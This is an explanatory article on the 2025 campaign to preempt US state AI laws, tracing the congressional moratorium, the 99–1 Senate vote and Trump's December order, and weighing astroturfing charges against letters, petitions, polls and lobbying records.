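# Astroturfing charges in the 2025 campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

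## The attempt to override state AI laws, and what an astroturfing charge alleges

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress, and then President Donald Trump, tried to stop American states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to work against state AI laws. Each side of the dispute accused the other of astroturfing, which here means passing off the wishes of a few rich sponsors as public opinion.

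Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The Constitution's supremacy clause gives Congress this power, which it often uses to replace state rules with a national one. The 2025 proposal would have paused enforcement of state AI laws without setting a national rule. It became known as the moratorium, as did its later, softer versions. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, treats moratoriums and preemption as legally distinct but argues that this pause would have worked much like broad preemption. The two sides disagreed about overriding state laws rather than about AI itself, so "supporters" and "opponents" of preemption are the accurate names for them.

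Supporters objected to a patchwork of state laws. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2025) that AI is not confined by state borders and that only the federal government should set rules for it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of regulations. Opponents replied that only the states were doing anything about AI's harms, and that the moratorium offered the public nothing in return.

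### Why supporters used a budget bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill can't be filibustered, so it needs only a simple majority. In the spring of 2025, Congress was already considering one, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried Trump's tax and spending plans. Weil (2025) judged in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the moratorium almost certainly lacked the votes to pass as ordinary legislation, and suggested that this was why it was in the reconciliation bill.

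Under the Byrd Rule, every provision in a reconciliation bill must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object to a provision that fails this test, and overturning a ruling against the provision takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, vets the bill beforehand, and senators usually drop whatever she advises against.

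The House drafters had tied the moratorium to $500 million for new computer systems at the Commerce Department. Weil thought the link was hopeless because the upgrade didn't require a decade without state AI enforcement. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum-wage increase, which would have affected the federal budget far more directly. Much of the Senate's rewriting was meant to get around this problem.

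### From the House vote to 1 July

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 13 May 2025. Under its main clause, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The wording varied slightly between versions, and the House text exempted criminal law. States could still have passed AI laws, though the Senate Commerce Committee doubted, in its *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, that many would pass laws they could not enforce. The full House approved the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, as Sullivan (2025) reported that day in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*.

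Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a Senate version on 5 June. It made the ban a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), the federal fund of about $42 billion for extending internet service. A state that kept enforcing AI laws would risk losing its share. The parliamentarian eventually accepted this approach, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

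How much money a state could lose remained in dispute. Insurance Journal (2025) described a revised text in late June under which states would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Center for American Progress read an earlier revision as still putting funding from the whole broadband programme at risk, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, made the same complaint about the text released on 25 June. The difference mattered because few governors could afford to forgo the broadband money. By late June, governors, attorneys general and legislators of both parties had written to Congress to oppose preemption.

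On Sunday 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticised the moratorium from the start. The pause would last five years and exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. But these laws would be exempt only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

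That condition became the main point of contention. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, wrote the same evening that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies and so would probably fail the test meant to protect it. They also expected companies to sue over every exempted law. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* read the deal more favorably, as simply naming more kinds of law that would be safe. On the wording alone, Arnold and Bullock seem to have the stronger argument, because a law written to restrain AI voice cloning can hardly avoid burdening AI more than other things.

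Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, saying the provision could let "Big Tech" keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to strike the whole moratorium. Axios (2025) calculated that the amendment needed four Republican votes if every Democrat backed it. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counted four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had publicly opposed the provision since the Senate debate began. Once Blackburn joined Cantwell on the amendment, the moratorium was probably lost.

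The Senate voted after four in the morning on Tuesday 1 July, during an overnight series of amendments. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Cruz said in a speech that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and that "outside interests" had opposed it. He blamed China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the many Republican state officials who had also objected.

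Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote (Axios, 2025). Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Because Cruz, its sponsor, had already given up on it, the 99–1 vote is weak evidence of what the 99 senators thought about preemption. The Senate passed the budget bill without the moratorium later that day, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

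### The defence bill and the December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. On 17 November, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Because Congress must pass that bill, it attracts proposals that would struggle to pass alone. The next day, Trump posted that overregulation by the states threatened the country's economic growth. On 2 December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported after the attempt had failed that the provision's text was still unclear.

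The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft, dated 19 November, leaked, and Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published it in full. Transformer observed that the draft's argument about interstate commerce closely resembled one that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. PYMNTS's *President Trump Halts Push to Block State-Level AI Regulations* relayed a Reuters report of 21 November that the plan was on hold, but the hold lasted less than three weeks.

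An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The one Trump signed on 11 December, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), works by lawsuits and money instead:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. Its permitted grounds include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.
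- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and pick out those that the task force should attack. The order itself names one target, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.
- States on that list would lose part of their BEAD money, the portion not meant for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
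- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look for ways in which federal rules might override state ones.

The broadband condition again uses federal funding to put pressure on states, an approach the Senate had rejected in July. The order also told presidential advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but exempt those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the draft law, so the order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety statute.

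### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Federal bills changed more during 2026 than the order did. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft named the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. It would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements.

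Unlike the moratorium, this draft offered a federal rule, but it still met resistance. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, said that it turned the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It aimed, among other things, to set uniform national standards for the most advanced models. Like the rest of the year's AI legislation, it made slow progress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

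By early December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, but none had become law.

### Astroturfing and its neighbours

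Astroturfing is presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public support while hiding who funds or directs it. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and "grassroots" politics, which starts with ordinary citizens. Accounts usually credit the term to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, who used the comparison in 1985 to describe a flood of mail that the insurance industry had prompted.

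An astroturfing charge alleges that a campaign conceals who is behind it, but much of what people call astroturfing involves no concealment. Altman's testimony was ordinary lobbying. He asked senators for a rule that would suit his company, and every senator in the room knew who he was. Advocacy groups that spend donors' money to persuade the public are also acting openly if they put their names on their work. When Americans for Responsible Innovation launched advertisements in Massachusetts in June 2026 urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, reporters could immediately identify the group behind them. Openness is a matter of degree, however, because a group can put its name on its advertisements and still keep its donors secret.

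Paid mobilisation is harder to classify. Suppose a trade association builds a website through which shop owners can write to their senators. The association has paid to generate the letters, and probably to write most of their text. If the owners agree with what they send and know who is asking, the support is real, and a critic can fairly say only that it would have been less vocal without the money. A critic can fairly say more if the association hides behind an invented citizens' group, or if the owners never saw the letters.

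By this standard, some of the angriest remarks of 2025 were not astroturfing charges. The "outside interests" Cruz referred to were mostly groups that had opposed preemption openly. The Center for American Progress called the push for preemption industry-driven, and based this on requests that companies had filed publicly with the White House. Both statements are about influence, and either could be true even if nobody had deceived the public about who was speaking.

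Four questions sort the charges that remain:

1. Did the organisers hide the sponsor? It matters here whether a reader of the advertisement, letter or post could have found out who paid.
2. Did they invent, pay or mislead the supporters? A made-up name, a paid endorser and a citizen who misunderstood a petition are different faults. Paying someone who already agrees, and saying so, is none of them.
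3. Was the message about preemption? A company or donor active in this fight may also run campaigns on data centres, China or an election.
4. Did it happen during the 2025 fight? A tactic exposed in 2026 shows what a sponsor was willing to do by then, and it cannot have swayed a vote in July 2025.

The first two decide whether something was astroturfing. The other two decide whether it belongs to this dispute.

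### A settled case: the net-neutrality comments

In 2017 the FCC repealed its net-neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency must take public comments before it changes a rule, and on this one it received more than 22 million. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gave figures for both sides:

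| Source of the fake comments | Position | Number | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors working for Broadband for America, an industry group | For repeal | More than 8.5 million | Internet providers and their trade groups, concealed |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million | None reported |
| Unidentified | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million | Unknown |

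The industry campaign meets the definition in full. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on it, and the organisers hid the industry's part. According to an internal planning document quoted in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, the effort would help provide "cover" for the repeal. The supporters were also fictitious, though their names belonged to real people. The group worked through lead generators, firms that collect and sell consumers' details, which were supposed to recruit willing commenters with offers such as gift cards. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traced one chain of hiring from the industry group to a political consultancy, then to a second company, then to a small advertising firm. That firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records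 stolen in a data breach. The last two questions are easy to answer here, since the comments addressed the rule under review and arrived while the FCC was deciding.

Fake comments supporting net neutrality, at about 9.3 million, outnumbered the broadband industry's. The student's were fraudulent, since he used software to submit them under false names, but they fit the definition of astroturfing poorly because the published accounts mention nobody who paid or directed him. Investigators could not trace the source of the remaining 1.6 million, so a charge of astroturfing there is unproven. The broadband industry is the worse offender when judged by who organised the fakes and concealed their source, even though the other side had more of them.

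The attorney general's office found that the organisers of the industry campaign had ignored warning signs. It found no evidence that the broadband companies, which had paid for the appearance of public support, had "direct knowledge of fraud". It concluded that the companies had not broken New York law, and they faced no penalty. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices.

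## Votes, letters, petitions and polls: who openly took sides

Governors, attorneys general and state legislators signed the main letters to Congress about state AI laws, so the names were easy to check, unlike those on the net-neutrality comments. These officials signed in public and answer to voters. Their letters are good evidence of their own views but weaker evidence of public opinion, partly because every signer was also defending the powers of a state office.

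### Officials' letters against preemption

| Date (2025) | Signatories | Party balance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 40 attorneys general | Both parties | The moratorium |
| 3 June | 260 legislators from all 50 states | 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats, 1 independent | The moratorium |
| 27 June | 17 governors | All Republican | The moratorium |
| 24 November | 280 legislators from 43 states | 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans, 1 independent | Preemption in the defence bill |
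| 25 November | 36 attorneys general | Both parties | Any federal ban on state AI laws |

The attorneys general who wrote in May objected mainly to the moratorium's breadth. *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list compiled by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, reproduces their warning that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws from legislatures of both parties. The legislators added that ten years without enforcement would keep states from responding to problems as the technology developed. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a similar letter, dated 26 June, on behalf of states, cities and counties.

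The governors' letter is the most telling of the five because its signers had political reasons to stay quiet. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led a group that Brown and O'Brien described as a majority of Republican governors. The Republican governors (2025) praised the budget bill and endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but asked congressional leaders to remove one provision, the moratorium. They cited Arkansas's law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law that requires disclosure when someone is dealing with an AI. They argued that the moratorium would suspend such protections while the country waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress.

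In November the attorneys general made much the same case against the second attempt, asking Congress to work with the states on federal rules instead of imposing a blanket ban. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) listed New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah as the lead states. The 36 signers came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included the attorneys general of Idaho, Louisiana and Tennessee as well as California's.

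The Republican share of legislators signing against preemption fell from half in June to 37 percent in November. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* put the November total at over 290, but its party figures add up to 280. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted that Trump had publicly asked Congress for preemption that month, which may have discouraged some Republicans from signing. The organisers may also have reached more Democrats.

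Those organisers were advocacy groups. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an announcement of the June letter, credited several organisations working on "responsible digital governance". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) publicised both letters, but its part in a later one is clearer. Senator Michael Moore's office said in *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) that ARI had helped organise and write a letter against the three-year preemption proposal of June 2026. That letter's 203 signers included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans.

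ARI did this work under its own name, so it was not astroturfing, but the letters were less spontaneous than phrases such as "lawmakers from every state" suggest. The country has nearly 7,400 state legislators, and fewer than one in 25 signed even the largest of these letters.

### The argument for one national rule

Officials, companies and think tanks also openly backed preemption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called removing state AI laws a matter of national security. Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the 2026 draft, said an extensive collection of state laws was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", according to Poynter (2025). After the Senate vote, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said America could not win a global race while conflicting state rules held back its companies.

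The patchwork argument does not depend on China, however. A developer usually trains one model and offers it nationwide. If large states impose different requirements, the developer must meet all of them or leave some markets, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who cannot vote there. A big company can afford the lawyers this requires, but a start-up may not. State laws meant to restrain the largest AI companies could therefore protect them from competition.

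Haykel (2025) opposed the proposal but gave one of the fairest summaries of the case for preemption. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for ARI, he accepted that preemption could spare small and medium-sized firms high compliance costs, reduce legal uncertainty and help American companies compete abroad. He objected to what this particular proposal would remove. He judged it would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and Utah's disclosure law, and might reach parts of a Texas data-privacy law that barely mentions AI.

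Supporters often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state lawmakers had filed in 2025, but most bills do not become law. By June, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 measures that year, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that Poynter quoted. That many could still be a burden on a small company.

The argument's larger weakness is that it supports a national rule, and the moratorium did not contain one. Lutnick nevertheless credited the bill with "creating a single national standard for AI". StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* quoted Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, as saying a substantive federal standard might have justified some preemption.

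Other prominent opponents would also have considered a different kind of preemption. ARI's Brad Carson said there was "room for a debate" on overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework, as MacKenzie reported in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The industry was not united behind the measure either, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called a ten-year moratorium without a federal plan "far too blunt an instrument." The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes his remark alongside objections from the Teamsters union and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

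### What the 99–1 vote can prove

Opponents have since cited the Senate vote as proof of overwhelming rejection, but probably far fewer senators had opposed the moratorium before that night. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among its most ardent Republican critics in late June. Those four and all 47 Democrats and independents would make 51 votes.

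The other 48 votes to strike came from Republicans, including Cruz, whose views cannot be inferred from the tally. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) cited a Politico report that a "visibly frustrated" Cruz himself urged the chamber to remove the provision. After its sponsor said that, Republicans who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and a leading opponent, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as though it might survive.

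Republicans also had different reasons for disliking the preemption provision. Axios reported that some thought their states had valuable AI laws and some objected to putting broadband grants at risk. A senator who objected only to the risk to grants might have accepted preemption in a bill that left them alone. Even the amendment's two sponsors did not reject federal control in principle. Cantwell said the vote would let Congress work on a national framework. Blackburn said states must stay free to legislate "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy.

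The vote shows that by the morning of 1 July the moratorium had no path through the Senate, and that only one senator was willing to go on record for it. When Blackburn made her deal with Cruz, campaign groups quickly attacked what they saw as a loophole that could leave Tennessee without its protections for children and artists (Axios, 2025). She then withdrew from the deal. The timing suggests that this open advocacy influenced her, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the letter that governors, including Tennessee's Bill Lee, had sent three days earlier.

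The same caution applies to the House vote that supporters won, because members were voting on the whole budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted against the bill if she had known it contained the moratorium.

### Counting petitioners and supporters

Soon after the House vote, ARI and two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, announced that they had collected 25,000 petitions against the moratorium in two weeks through a public website, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. On 17 June a larger coalition, which included all three groups, claimed more than 60,000 signers in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). Because of this overlap, the second count may well include the first.

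The 60,000 people who signed the coalition's petition asked the Senate to remove the ban from the budget bill. The organisers named themselves and described their work as a campaign. They also called it "grassroots", which describes the signers better than it describes the professional staff who recruited them. Because the signers chose to take part, their views can't be generalised to the whole electorate.

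Build American AI campaigned for a national standard and has claimed nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. It is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston wrote in spring 2026 that the group had built its list of supporters "through extensive paid advertising". He does not break down how people joined, and he is a critic who says the same political network has attacked him personally.

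Even if he is right, the people who answered the advertisements may be real supporters. It matters more what the million agreed to, which Johnston's article does not report. Someone who clicked on a message about American leadership in AI has not necessarily asked Congress to override a state law on chatbots. Until the group shows what its supporters signed, the figure is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of support for preemption.

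Build American AI's national campaign began on 24 November 2025, almost five months after the Senate vote on the moratorium. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* reported a plan to organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the campaign's first week. Those calls could have affected the fight over the defence bill, but would have come too late for the one over the moratorium.

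### How question wording moved the polls

Polls can avoid the main flaw of petitions because the pollster chooses whom to ask, but the sponsor usually chooses the questions. Three organisations that had taken sides commissioned polls before the Senate voted: Common Sense Media (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025), the Institute for Family Studies (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*), and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies (*National AI Attitudes Survey*, June 2025).

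| Sponsor and its position | Pollster, dates and sample | What voters were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, against the moratorium | Echelon Insights, 20–22 May, 1,022 voters | Supporting or opposing a budget-bill provision to stop states regulating AI for ten years | 59% oppose, 25% support |
| Institute for Family Studies, against | YouGov, 18 June, 763 people who voted in 2024 | Supporting or opposing federal legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |
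| TechNet, for preemption | Morning Consult, 3–4 June, 2,065 registered voters | One national AI development policy, or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |

Responses to the Common Sense poll varied with the wording of the question. When asked directly, 59 percent of respondents opposed the provision; Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* put support at 25 percent. When the pollster asked whether they agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", 81 percent said yes. The gap was wider among Republicans, of whom 50 percent opposed the provision and 78 percent agreed with the statement.

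The wording of the second question makes agreement more likely. It starts with a remark that hardly anyone would dispute, describes the policy as forcing states to the sidelines, and leaves out the case for a pause. Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. The 59 percent is therefore the better measure, although that question is also flawed, because voters who disliked Trump's budget bill had a reason to oppose anything in it. ARI's announcement of its petitions quoted only the 81 percent.

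The Institute for Family Studies asked a simpler question and offered "not sure" as an answer. Its 55 percent is close to Common Sense's 59, which makes both more believable. In November it asked about adding a similar provision to a military spending bill, and its *Poll* reported 57 percent against, 19 percent in favour and 24 percent unsure. The institute's summary claimed "majorities across parties", but only 43 percent of Trump voters opposed the measure, with 25 percent in favour and 32 percent unsure. The same article counted a September poll as evidence against preemption. In that poll, voters preferred making chatbots safer for children to advancing and subsidising the AI industry by nine to one. Few people would choose the industry over children's safety, whatever they thought of state laws.

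TechNet's poll asked a different question. It told people to choose between one national policy and 50 state ones "even if neither is exactly right", with no option to answer "both" or "don't know". On other questions in the survey that offered "don't know", around a fifth of voters often chose it. The pollster then gave respondents a series of statements, most of them about the burden of state laws, the needs of start-ups and the race with China, and asked again. Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 76 percent.

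Linda Moore, TechNet's president, used the higher figure in an article arguing for a pause on state laws. She wrote that 76 percent of voters "support a single national policy", but left out the qualification that neither option might be right. Support rose only five points from the 71 percent recorded before most of the arguments, so persuasion within the survey explains little of the result. The choice voters were given explains more, and nobody asked them whether states should stop enforcing their laws while Congress had nothing to replace them.

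In TechNet's own poll, 70 percent of respondents agreed that national standards would help companies comply across state lines and could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". The moratorium would have left states little room to do that, because it would have banned enforcement of nearly all state AI laws.

### Testing the claim of "broad public demand"

Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, told CNBC in November that there was "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI". There is good support for the claim that the public wants congressional action. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted a few weeks after the Senate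 vote. Respondents saw arguments for and against proposals before Congress, and experts from each side had reviewed those arguments beforehand. On AI that makes important decisions about people's lives, majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but 79 percent still wanted such systems to pass a government test before use.

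That result is a reason to read both sides' polls cautiously, because people can agree with an argument and still reject the policy it is meant to support. The large majorities in TechNet's polling who worried about a patchwork of state laws, and the 81 percent in Common Sense's polling who disliked sidelining states, may include many people who would decide differently on an actual proposal.

The Maryland result also shows that the action people wanted from Congress was regulation. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that 58 percent of respondents in an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll favoured strict government regulation of AI, including 54 percent of Republicans. Neither survey included a question about which level of government should have final authority, so neither can settle the dispute over preemption.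 Opponents sometimes overlooked this. In a letter that Representative Doris Matsui (2025) published in November, House members cited a Gallup finding that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, and offered it as proof that Americans rejected a moratorium.

The second half of Leamer's claim, about a uniform approach, has some support in the polls. When TechNet's question gave voters only two options, most chose one national policy. But in the Common Sense poll, which allowed a third answer, 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. The two sides' results are compatible. If 71 percent of voters prefer a national policy to 50 state ones and 59 percent oppose blocking the states for ten years, then at least 30 percent must hold both views.

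Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future was trying to keep out of Congress, told CNBC that he strongly agreed there should eventually be a federal standard, and that the real dispute was whether to stop the states before one existed. In none of these polls were voters asked whether they would give up state laws in exchange for federal rules, with both described to them. "Broad public demand" therefore fairly describes the wish for federal rules, but not any wish to cancel state laws first.

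TechNet's second poll, taken on 22–24 November, also found little support for presidential action. In the *National Tracking Poll* (TechNet, 2025), 71 percent of voters again chose a national policy, rising to 75 percent by the end of the survey. Asked who should make the decision, 49 percent of the 1,978 voters said Congress and 17 percent said the president. Trump signed the December order less than three weeks later.

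## Money and lobbying records: who paid for each side

Federal records identify many of the companies and donors on both sides of the preemption fight, but rarely link a payment to the moratorium. An organisation that lobbies Congress must file quarterly reports listing its lobbyists, the subjects they worked on and the total it spent, but it need not state which side it took or how much it spent on any one provision. One report from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), for example, gives a single figure of $230,000 for the quarter's lobbying.

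Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but dark-money groups do not have to. The public learns who funds a dark-money group only if the donor or the group discloses it, or if a reporter finds the payment in tax records.

### What the technology companies spent

In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying the federal government on AI at least once, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for Public Citizen, which had petitioned against the moratorium. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Companies and their trade groups hired 82 percent of the AI lobbyists, counting each lobbyist once per client.

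These figures overstate the effort devoted to AI. They include every lobbyist whose filings mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once in a year, and most of these lobbyists also worked on other subjects. The figures also combine supporters and opponents of preemption, because the filings don't distinguish them.

Spending totals also don't show how much went to lobbying for preemption. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, from Issue One, a political reform group critical of the industry, put the 2025 federal lobbying spending of eight large technology companies at $71 million, including a record $26.29 million from Meta. Issue One's earlier analysis, Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, covered the first half of the year, when Congress was considering the moratorium. The eight companies spent about $36 million in those six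 months, which leaves about the same amount for the second half. Meta's $13.8 million in the first half was only 1.5 percent more than it had spent in the same period of 2024, when there was no moratorium to lobby for.

These totals show little sign of a special effort by the companies in the spring of 2025, but lobbyists already on the payroll could have worked on the moratorium at no extra cost. The $71 million also includes $8.3 million from ByteDance, which was fighting a law that required it to sell TikTok.

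### A top priority that few companies discussed

Press reports were clearer about what the companies wanted. Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the ban a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz six days before the Senate vote. On the morning of the vote, Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as "the top priority" for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

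Most companies left the public argument to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS. Microsoft was a partial exception. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, told Bloomberg that the country must avoid 50 conflicting state approaches to AI safety. Some investors and founders were blunter. Marc Andreessen shared posts in favour of the ban on state AI laws, and Palmer Luckey of the defence company Anduril called the ban "absolutely critical".

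A company that leaves lobbying to a trade association can seek an unpopular measure without having to defend it. This isn't astroturfing, because it is well known that the Chamber of Commerce represents business. Bloomberg's June article gave no source for its account of Meta's priorities, and Meta's lobbying filings cannot confirm it. The two reports and Humphries's statement are good evidence that these companies favoured preemption, but not of how hard each one worked for it.

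### Who paid for the advertisements

A year before the moratorium, a campaign against AI regulation had already hidden a company's role. Between February and June 2024, the American Edge Project spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads warning that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and help China. Many asked readers to send their representatives a template letter against "anti-innovation legislation", without naming a bill. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that Meta provided $38 million of the group's income in its 2019 and 2020 financial years. The group did not have to name the source of a further $47.5 million in 2021–22.

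The name "American Edge Project" gives Facebook users no indication of the group's link to Meta, so it fits the definition of a front group. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, didn't address the funding when Transformer asked for comment, and said the group was informing people about a Chinese threat to American technology. The template letter went out in 2024 and concerned legislation "in Washington" rather than state laws. The letter campaign shows that a Meta-funded group had used this method before, but it doesn't show that anyone used it for the moratorium.

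The largest campaigns for preemption began only after the Senate voted. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in late August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, warned of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation (Fortune, 2025). Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Meta announced a California super PAC a day later and a national one soon after, according to Future Caucus.

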